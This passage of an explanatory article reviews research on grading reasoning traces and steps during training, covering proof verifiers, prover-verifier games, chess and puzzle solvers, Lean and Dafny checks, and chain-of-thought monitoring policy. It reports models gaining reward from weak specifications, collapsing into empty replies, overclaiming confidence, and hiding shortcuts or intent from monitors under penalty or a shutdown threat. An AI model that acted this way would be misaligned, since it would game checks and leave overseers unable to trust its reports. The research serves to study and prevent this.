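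A reward of 0 for flawed answers may be too generous. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 when flawed right answers earned full marks, 34.6 when they earned 1/3, 36.8 at 0 and 39.6 at −1/3. (The paper's table prints 1/3 and −1/3 as the size of the penalty, but by its own formula they are the rewards.)

FAPO also shortened rollouts late in training, which Ding and colleagues attribute to less self-correction. A judge that looks for the first error may well count a mistake that the model later fixes, which would push the model to get each step right the first time.

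### Grading proofs that have no answer to check

VeriGate and FAPO both need a known final answer. Proof problems have none, so a judge can grade only the steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek-AI trained to write and judge proofs.

They began with the judge, which they call the verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The verifier describes a proof's faults and then gives it a score $s'$. The verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the experts' score, provided its response has the right format.

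This reward ignores the analysis, so if a proof deserves 0, the verifier can earn full marks by reporting a fault that doesn't exist and scoring the proof 0. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, also on experts' scores, to check whether the faults in the verifier's analysis are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the second judge's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. The second judge both rewarded and measured this improvement, so human ratings might show a smaller one.

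### Paying the model to admit its mistakes

The model that writes proofs, the generator, had a weakness of its own. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So the reward covers the self-assessment too. Leaving out the format check, it is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment, from 0 to 1. The table assumes $m = 1$ for an accurate self-assessment:

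| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed (0) | Admits the flaw, scores itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | Denies the flaw, scores itself 1 | 0.00 |
| Small gap (0.5) | Admits the gap, scores itself 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Small gap (0.5) | Denies the gap, scores itself 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Complete (1) | Scores itself 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete (1) | Invents a fatal flaw, scores itself 0 | 0.76 |

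For a given proof, an honest account always gets a higher reward than a false one, but the quality of the proof affects the reward more. An honest account of a worthless proof therefore gets a lower reward than a false account of a nearly complete one. The model can best raise its reward by finding a flaw and repairing it before answering, which is what the researchers wanted.

The formula doesn't reward the generator for reporting doubt, though. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being worthless. Claiming a perfect score earns 0.144 on average from the second term, claiming 0 earns 0.096, and claiming 0.5 earns at most 0.12. So the generator gets the most reward on average by claiming a perfect score whenever it estimates that its proof is more likely than not to be complete.

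### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The second judge checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times. The analysis stands if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
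4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

Repetition helps because one check often misses a subtle flaw. If a check finds the flaw 10% of the time, 64 checks will find it at least once 99.9% of the time. But repetition also multiplies false alarms. If a check wrongly reports a fault in a sound proof 2% of the time, 64 checks will produce at least one false alarm 73% of the time. The second judge is meant to remove these false alarms, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced the experts entirely.

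### The results, and where provers stand now

For the hardest problems, the researchers used a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs in light of the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results:

| Contest | Result |
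|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own work. This suggests the self-assessment works, at least at this level of effort. The experiments don't include a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed.

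These were outstanding scores in November 2025. By the end of 2026, AI systems had gone beyond contest problems to prove famous open conjectures, and computers had checked major proofs line by line. Learned judges remain important for proofs in ordinary language, but they still miss errors.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that strong and weak judges accept sound proofs at about the same rate and differ mainly in how many flawed ones they catch. A majority vote over repeated checks hardly helped, because most checks miss a subtle flaw. Rejecting a proof as soon as any check found a fault worked better. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 68% to 84%, while the share of sound proofs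 it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

Part of that fall comes from human grading errors. Huang and colleagues read 20 proofs that human graders had marked as sound but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and only two of the rejections were nonsense. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. Strict rejection therefore suits a strong judge, while a weak one needs something like DeepSeek's second judge to filter out invented faults.

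### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Sometimes the checker is much weaker than the model, as when a person has to judge the work of a very capable system. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a far weaker model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*).

The game has two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a small verifier. The prover should write solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Each round starts with training a fresh verifier on samples from earlier rounds to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains against that verifier.

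The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score $V'$, which is measured relative to the average for that problem and role. A convincing solution, with $V'$ above 0, earns $V'$ if it suits the role and $-V'$ if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. A helpful prover can therefore lose more for an unconvincing right answer (−1) than for a slightly convincing wrong one (−0.5, for example). Training went worse with a reward that put correctness first.

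In the test, people had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a primary-school word problem. When training rewarded only right answers, the model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. People became slower and less accurate at judging it. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the untrained model, and the prover solved many more problems than before training.

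The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow.

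Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by letting the model reason freely and then having it write a separate, checkable solution. DeepSeekMath-V2 works this way, with a verifier that grades the proof in the final response but not the reasoning trace before it.

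## How can programs check the steps during training?

A learned judge can miss errors, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. A program that compares a step with a known fact is harder to fool, but it works only if the model writes the step in a form the program can extract and the program has something to compare it with.

A short program can find the pattern "number × number = number" in the false line "17 × 4 = 58", do the multiplication and mark the line wrong. The same program would miss the mistake in "four more seventeens bring another 58". In a trace about who should win a contract dispute, a program could extract every claim but would have nothing to check most of them against.

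### Claims that a chess engine can check

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this idea mainly on chess, where strong engines can judge almost any claim about a position. They call their method verifiable process supervision (VPS). The model sees a position with 27 legal moves on average and has to find the best one. Training works like this:

1. **Imitation.** A program turns 10,000 positions analysed by the engine Stockfish into traces with a fixed format. Each trace goes through the engine's top three moves. For each move it gives facts such as what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play would probably continue, and the chance of winning. The last line names the best move. The model learns the format from these traces.
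2. **Extraction.** During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, and simple text patterns pick out the claims.
3. **Comparison.** A program compares each claim with Stockfish's analysis, which the researchers computed beforehand. A stated chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's, and the credit falls steadily to zero at 10 points. A missing claim gets nothing.
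4. **Consistency.** The program also checks that the final move is the one to which the trace gave the highest chance of winning.

The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score for skill $k$, from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1.

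The weights shift towards whatever the model does worst. For each skill, the program keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of recent scores and computes

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1-\mu_j)/T}}$$

A minimum weight keeps every skill in play. Here is an invented case with three skills and $T = 1$:

| Skill | Running average | Weight | Claim in this trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the move give check? | 0.90 | 0.20 | Right | 1.00 |
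| Chance of winning | 0.30 | 0.36 | Off by 5 points | 0.51 |
| Likely continuation | 0.10 | 0.44 | Only the first move right | 0.40 |

The reasoning reward is 0.56. With equal weights it would be 0.64, because the easy claim about check would count for more.

The real runs covered seven skills. The weight for recognising checks dropped from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps, because the model learned that skill almost at once. The weight for the likely continuation rose to 0.24, nearly a quarter of the reasoning reward, but the model hardly learned that skill, and its training score on it stayed below 0.05. Compared with fixed weights, the shifting weights helped only modestly when the model had first imitated 10,000 traces. When it had first imitated a million, they cut the average error in the chance of winning from 22.0 points to 18.7.

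### What the checks changed

These are the results for two models with 8 billion parameters. Consistency is the share of positions in which the final move is the one that the trace rated highest:

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
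| or VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| or VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

The checks did not change accuracy, but they made the traces much better. They made each training step only slightly longer, about 630 seconds instead of 610.

Kim and colleagues infer that the Llama model's choice contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions after outcome-only training. That inference may be too strong, because a missing claim counts as an error of 100 points. After the same training, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero. A model that stated real estimates could hardly do that badly, so it must have almost stopped giving usable ones. Missing claims probably explain some of the larger models' inconsistency too, since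 the training rewarded only the final move and did nothing to encourage stating the claims.

The measures in the table also closely match the rewards that VPS trains on, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A better test is whether the model uses what it writes. When the researchers altered the stated chances of winning so that a different move had the highest chance, the VPS model changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-trained model.

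But a consistent trace can be wrong. After VPS, Qwen3-8B's estimates of the chance of winning were still off by 22 points on average, and it described captures correctly only 61.5% of the time.

The researchers repeated the experiment on primary-school word problems with Qwen3-0.6B. This time the program checked whether each calculation in the trace was correct, and whether the answer matched the trace's conclusion:

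| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| then outcome reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| or VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The pattern is the same as in chess, but the check is weaker. A calculator can confirm that 17 × 4 = 68, but it can't check whether the problem required multiplying 17 by 4. Traces that do correct arithmetic on the wrong quantities would pass, and Puduppully and colleagues found that such traces are common on hard problems.

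### A solver that scores each action

The trace doesn't need a fixed format if the program checks the model's actions instead. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three multi-move games and used a solver to score every move. A move earns +1 if the solver would choose it or rates it as equally good. Most other legal moves earn 0, and illegal or unreadable ones earn −1.

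Each game needs its own solver. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, it has the solution and favors the cells with the fewest remaining options. A wrong digit earns −1. In Minesweeper, it uses the visible clues to calculate the probability that each cell hides a mine.

The model writes four responses at every position, and training compares their scores. Suppose that on a Minesweeper board two responses reveal cells that must be safe, one takes an unnecessary gamble, and one names a cell that doesn't exist. The scores are +1, +1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.25, so they differ from it by +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The program then plays one of the best moves and repeats the process at the next position. An outcome reward would penalize every move in a lost game, including the good ones.

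These are the percentages of games solved:

| Game | Before training | Outcome reward | Reward for each move | The solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

The two kinds of training used different amounts of total computation, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the Sudoku and Minesweeper gaps are too large to dismiss.

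The solver has to be reliable, because even a fairly small error rate can apparently remove most of the benefit. When the researchers swapped the scores of good and mediocre Sokoban moves 20% of the time, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. When they swapped them 40% of the time, it was 16.8%, which is about the same given the noise in these tests.

This method rewards the outcome of each move and doesn't check reasoning in the usual sense. A model that picks a safe cell by luck gets the same +1 as one that deduces it. Rewarding each move leaves less room for errors to cancel out, and careful deduction should score higher than guessing over many boards, but the text before each move can still be nonsense.

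Where no solver exists, Yuan and colleagues tried using a stronger model instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on simulated customer service and compared its actions with those of DeepSeek V4 Flash. On new airline tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% after outcome-only training. In telecoms, which wasn't part of the training, it scored 22.5%, hardly better than its 20.2% before training. The stronger model can also be wrong, so this version loses the main advantage of a solver.

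### Checks on intermediate products

Even free-form traces often contain parts that a program can check. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) extract these parts and ignore the surrounding text. For mathematics, their program recomputes numerical equalities. For questions about documents, it checks that cited passages occur in the source. For code, it reruns the tests that the model ran on each version. For images, it repeats the crops that the model made.

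The scores for one attempt add up to a process reward $P$ between 0 and 1. With $E$ as the outcome reward, the total is

$$R = wE + (1-w)P$$

For the first 50 of 500 training updates, $w$ is 1, so only the answer counts. After that, the program draws a new random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of rollouts. If $w$ is 0.3, a wrong answer with flawless products earns 0.7, more than the 0.3 for a right answer with no valid products. If $w$ is 0.7, the two rewards swap.

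Training with program-checked steps raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy over five benchmarks to 48.0%, from 45.0% with an outcome reward. The 9-billion-parameter version rose from 51.4% to 53.7%. When a learned judge replaced the checks, the smaller model reached 46.4%. The judge did slightly better than the checks on visual mathematics (35.2% against 34.5%), where the program could confirm that the model had cropped an image as stated, but not that it had interpreted the image correctly.

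On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several documents, the researchers also trained the model on process rewards alone, which it earned for finding the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. It scored 47.3%, up from 46.8% before training. The outcome reward alone gave 57.7%, and both together gave 61.4%. Rewarding the model for finding relevant passages helped when it was also learning to answer, but barely improved its answers otherwise.

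### How a proof checker works

Calculations and citations are fragments of an argument. A proof assistant can check the whole argument, as long as someone writes it in a formal language. The best known is Lean. Here is 17 × 24 as a small Lean proof (invented for illustration):

```
example : 17 * 24 = 408 := by
  calc
    17 * 24 = 17 * 20 + 17 * 4 := by norm_num
    _ = 340 + 68 := by norm_num
    _ = 408 := by norm_num
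```

The first line states what the proof has to show. Each line below "calc" makes one claim, which Lean justifies by arithmetic using "norm_num". If 68 is changed to 58, Lean rejects the line with 340 + 58 because it no longer equals the line before. It also rejects the last line. In harder proofs, each step has to follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. Lean accepts the proof only if every step passes. Otherwise it reports where the proof failed and what remains to be shown.

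The simplest training reward is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. This is an outcome reward, but the outcome is the argument itself, so a model can't earn it by reaching a true conclusion through false steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) notes that systems such as DeepSeek-Prover learned to write proofs this way. The drawback is that a nearly complete proof also scores 0.

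### What VeriLogic checks

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean on puzzles in ordinary language. Each puzzle gives some premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one of them, Elian is sophisticated, can't be both sophisticated and unrefined, and either is unrefined or has good taste. Nobody in the puzzle can have both good and bad taste, so the statement "Elian has bad taste" is false.

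An AI model first translates the premises and the statement into Lean. The model in training then writes three sections. In one it argues that the statement is true and gives a Lean proof of it, in another it argues that the statement is false and gives a Lean proof of its opposite, and in the third it argues that the premises don't settle the matter. It ends each section with a yes or no, and the response with a final answer.

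The reward for the final answer and format applies to the whole response. Each section also gets its own reward, which affects only the tokens in that section. This reward depends on whether the section's verdict is right, whether Lean accepts the proof, and whether the verdict, proof and final answer are consistent. For example, if a section correctly labels a statement as true but its proof fails, it gets credit for the verdict but none for the proof. It also gets none for consistency, because it claimed a proof it didn't have.

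These are average accuracies for Qwen3-8B on six sets of puzzles:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Puzzle in words | 80.7% |
| Puzzle with Lean translation | 90.0% |
| then training with random rewards | 91.9% |
| or with the answer and format reward | 92.7% |
| or with section rewards as well | 93.7% |
| Section rewards, plus up to three repairs of failed proofs | 96.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the translation, before any training. The section rewards improved on the answer and format reward by one point, and random rewards came within two points of the section rewards. So there is little evidence that training on Lean's checks helped this model. Lean was more useful afterwards, when the model could read its error messages and try again. Over the repair rounds, the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4%.

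VeriLogic also leaves much unchecked. Lean checks the formal proofs but not the prose beside them. The section arguing for "unknown" has no proof at all, and two failed proofs don't show that a statement is undecidable, since the model may not have found a valid proof. Lean also can't check whether the translation matches the original puzzle. The researchers kept only puzzles whose translation Lean could process and, for true and false statements, only those with an accepted proof. They applied the same filter to the test puzzles, so accuracy on unfiltered puzzles may well be lower.

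### A checked proof can be unreadable

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, or 340,000 pages at 50 lines per page. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

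The proof's steps are correct by the highest standard available, and correct steps are the first property that people want from a trace. But no person could have followed the proof from beginning to end. A reward for passing the checker wouldn't change that, because it is the same for a clear proof as for an extremely long one. Training would also need a penalty for length or redundant steps.

Checking makes it safe to shorten a proof later. Anyone can delete steps that seem unnecessary, or replace a thousand lines with ten, and run Lean again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the deleted lines weren't needed.

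People still have to read the statement at the top, because Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes that statement. The statement is often much shorter than the proof. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Specialists can examine that statement without reading any proof.

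This division of labour is spreading. Lean's website describes a library project called Tau Ceti, in which people plan the work, AI systems write and review the proofs, and Lean checks them. Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced three results with Lean-checked proofs in September 2026, but held back another, about the equations of fluid flow, because the check hadn't finished.

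### When the formal statement is wrong

Training needs thousands of formal statements, and nobody examines each one as closely as a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In experiments that show what can happen as a result, Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each task states what the program must guarantee and a solver tries to prove that it does. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. On tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.58.

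Much of this was hollow. One task, called "Cowbell Packing", required only that the result be at least zero, so the model wrote a program that returned zero. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, but its formal statement already contained a function that computed the area, so the model's program called that function. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met the requirements as written.

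Tan then took a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that another AI model rated as faithful, not too revealing and not trivial. On these, the average reward peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10. A larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts did better. Its share of tasks with verified solutions rose from 5% to 31%. But 97% of its successes in the logged validation runs came on the first attempt, so it had mainly learned to write better first drafts.

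Writing good formal statements is slow even for experts. Tan mentions a project in which a team of mathematicians took a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean. Proofs in ordinary language avoid this step, but a trained model has to grade them, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

Most subjects have no checker because they lack the exact rules of chess, puzzles, arithmetic, code and formal mathematics. No program is close to being able to verify a legal or medical argument. The plug-in checks apply a little more widely, since a program can confirm in any field that a quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the conclusion.

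A fixed format could also restrict how a model thinks. A form with slots for candidate moves has no obvious place for "this whole plan is wrong, start again". In chess, the format didn't reduce accuracy. With outcome rewards alone, Qwen3-8B found the best move 53.4% of the time if it had first learned the format and 50.7% if it hadn't. But these are short tasks whose structure the researchers knew in advance, and such a format may not suit problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

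### Effects on length

Few of these experiments measured length. In Tan's run with several attempts, the output per attempt fell from about 220 tokens to between 125 and 130 while the success rate rose. The reward included a penalty for long outputs, but it began only at 5,120 tokens, so it can't have caused the drop. Part of the shortening came from runs that failed at first, 52.5% of which later shrank to empty or nearly empty edits in the training logs. The output was also program code, which may behave differently from a reasoning trace.

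Kim and colleagues give no trace lengths for VPS, but checks may make traces longer, since the Llama model discussed 4.9 different moves per position after VPS, up from 2.6 after imitation. A set format may still help a trace to end. In one of their examples, a model trained only on outcomes repeated the same paragraph until it reached its length limit, without settling on either of two moves, while the VPS model assessed three moves and chose the right one.

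## What goes wrong when the trace itself is graded?

A model can raise its trace's grade by reasoning better or by writing text that the grader scores more highly even though the reasoning is no better. If the second is easier, training changes the trace without improving the model's performance. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task.

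### Adding up the step scores

DeepSeek-AI dropped step graders partly because models learned to exploit them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of this exploitation on how training combines the scores. Using the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they trained a grader that gives good steps positive scores and wrong steps negative ones. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, as VeriGate does.

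Cheng and colleagues use the weakest step instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score, $r_w$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Everything up to the weakest step shares its score, and later steps get nothing. Here are both rules on an invented attempt at 17 × 24, before any comparison with other attempts:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the weakest step |
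|---|---|---|---|
| Split 24 into 20 and 4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Multiply each part by 17, then add | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

With the sum, training reinforces the planning and discourages all the calculation, even the correct line. The same thing happened in a real rollout that the researchers show. Its three planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps got negative credit, although the grader had rated two of them as good, and the model learned to plan and then stop.

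As with VeriGate's sums, padding can also pay. These are the totals for four invented responses:

| Response | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt above | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| The two planning steps alone | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| The plan, then four restatements of it at 0.8 each | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| A complete, correct solution in five steps | 4.4 | 0.8 |

The padded plan scores higher than the correct solution when step scores are summed. The weakest-step rule removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. But it scores the bare plan as highly as the finished solution, so it does not reward the model for finishing.

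### What the weakest-step rule fixed

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the weakest-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for an outcome reward. Training with the weakest-step rule took about 30% as many steps as training with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH500.

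Then, at about step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The grader's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. This eventually happened in every run that relied on the grader alone, and the 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model. Cheng and colleagues blame the grader's design, which scores each step without access to later ones and so can't distinguish a polite opening from a complete response. The weakest-step rule doesn't help, because a single harmless line has no weak step.

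Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems (800 of 8,000) prevented this collapse and raised the best average to 53.3%. Most of this gain came from AMC, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the three ways of training this model differed by less than a point on average. Two other starting models also scored highest with the mixture, by two to three points.

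The remaining failures came from small details of the set-up. One way of comparing responses penalised those with more steps, so the model put its whole solution into a single step, which defeats the purpose of grading steps. In a run that doubled the weight of the grader's scores, the model suddenly began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer check passed them, and the grader's training data contained no such repetition. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses no reward hardly helped, because the model began to produce kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

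### A penalty that reached the trace

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a subtle failure at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An invented group of four rollouts shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, and that a judge takes away 1 if the trace mentions a shortcut:

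| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task and passes | 1 | +1 |
| Takes a shortcut, mentions it and passes | 0 | −1 |
| Takes a shortcut, doesn't mention it and passes | 1 | +1 |
| Tries to solve the task and fails | 0 | −1 |

If a model takes a shortcut and its trace happens not to mention it, training reinforces that trace exactly as much as one that reaches a real solution. Traces that hide the shortcut therefore become more probable, even if the model never intends to deceive anyone.

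The details come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the same training, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent ones rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but a developer who judged progress by the wording of the traces would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

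In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the traces into account, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which an ordinary reward for passing tests might have encouraged anyway.

### The case for leaving traces alone

Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI similarly aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on traces, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It already uses monitors that read traces to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its leading models and in agents that work inside the company. A trace is useful evidence of misbehaviour largely because the model gains nothing by leaving the misbehaviour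 out.

The best argument for this policy is that the damage from grading the trace would be hard to notice. If a model still takes shortcuts but no longer mentions them, its trace looks just like that of a model that has stopped taking them. If the monitor is also the grader, its readings improve in both cases.

The word "strong" in the policy matters because the effect of grading the trace depends on how much pressure it applies. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that adding a monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better aligned as long as the pressure was low. Under enough pressure, models learned to hide their intent in the trace, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the paper in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Mowshowitz wants an absolute rule that developers train only on the output and never on the signals they use to find out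 how the model reached it. That rule is safer if nobody knows how much pressure is too much, but it would also exclude VPS, length penalties and even DeepSeek-AI's small reward for keeping R1's traces in one language.

### The case for training them

People who reward steps reply that outcome rewards also change an ungraded trace, often for the worse. Yu and colleagues measured falls in the trace's causal importance under outcome rewards. In chess experiments by Kim and colleagues, outcome-only training made Qwen3-8B consider fewer distinct moves per position, 1.65 instead of 2.20.

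Kim and colleagues also ran outcome-only training on models that hadn't first learned the fixed format, which answers the objection that the format caused the decline. Three judge models rated the traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At equal accuracy, the Qwen and Llama models averaged 2.6 and 2.3 with outcome-only training, and 3.4 and 3.3 with VPS. Training hadn't used these judges, so the VPS models couldn't have learned what they rate highly. But the ratings partly measure style, and a tidy format probably raises them.

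There is also evidence that a model can become less open even when its trace is not graded. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which supervising only the output led to obscured reasoning that carried over to new tasks. It also reproduces an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026) on a customer-service model. The model first learned from documents to conceal product defects, then read documents describing a monitor and a threat of shutdown. Its traces became less open, although none of the documents contained an example of obscured reasoning.

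The two groups have partly different concerns. OpenAI and Google want a trace to reveal misconduct, while Yu, Kim and their colleagues want it to support the answer. Penalising a trace that admits a shortcut directly rewards the model for not mentioning it, whereas rewarding a correct statement about which piece a move captures does not. The effect of grading a trace therefore depends on what is rewarded as well as how strong the pressure is.

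### Grading the presented argument only

One compromise is to grade only the argument that the model presents and not its private working, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with proofs. This works well for proofs because if every step is valid, it doesn't matter how the model found them. But an agent's report on its own work can leave out a test that the agent deleted, even if every sentence in the report is true. Readers may need the private working to discover the omission.

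Google's comparison run comes closest to direct evidence that reasoning stays transparent when it isn't graded, but it covers only one run and one measure. The finding by Hadida and colleagues is evidence against this. A likely reason is that the same weights produce both the trace and the report, and GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all its tokens. If a judge marks down reports that mention a shortcut, and traces that mention it tend to lead to such reports, training makes those traces less probable too. Grading only the report therefore reduces the pressure on the trace but doesn't remove it.

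### Checking facts

Another compromise is to reward only claims that a program can check against facts. A false claim then gets no reward, however convincing it sounds. VPS is the best evidence that this works, because it improved the traces without lowering accuracy.

But the claims it checked concerned only chess positions and the arithmetic in primary-school word problems. A trace can state every required fact correctly and still omit something nobody thought to require, so these results don't show whether the same model's traces would mention a shortcut it had used. Most reasoning also contains few claims that a program can check. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that some factual checking can still help there, since checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept a fallible grader useful for longer.

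### Rewarding what the trace reveals

Anwar and colleagues train the trace directly but use no judge of its content. Their reward measures how much a trace reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. Trace $i$ earns

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

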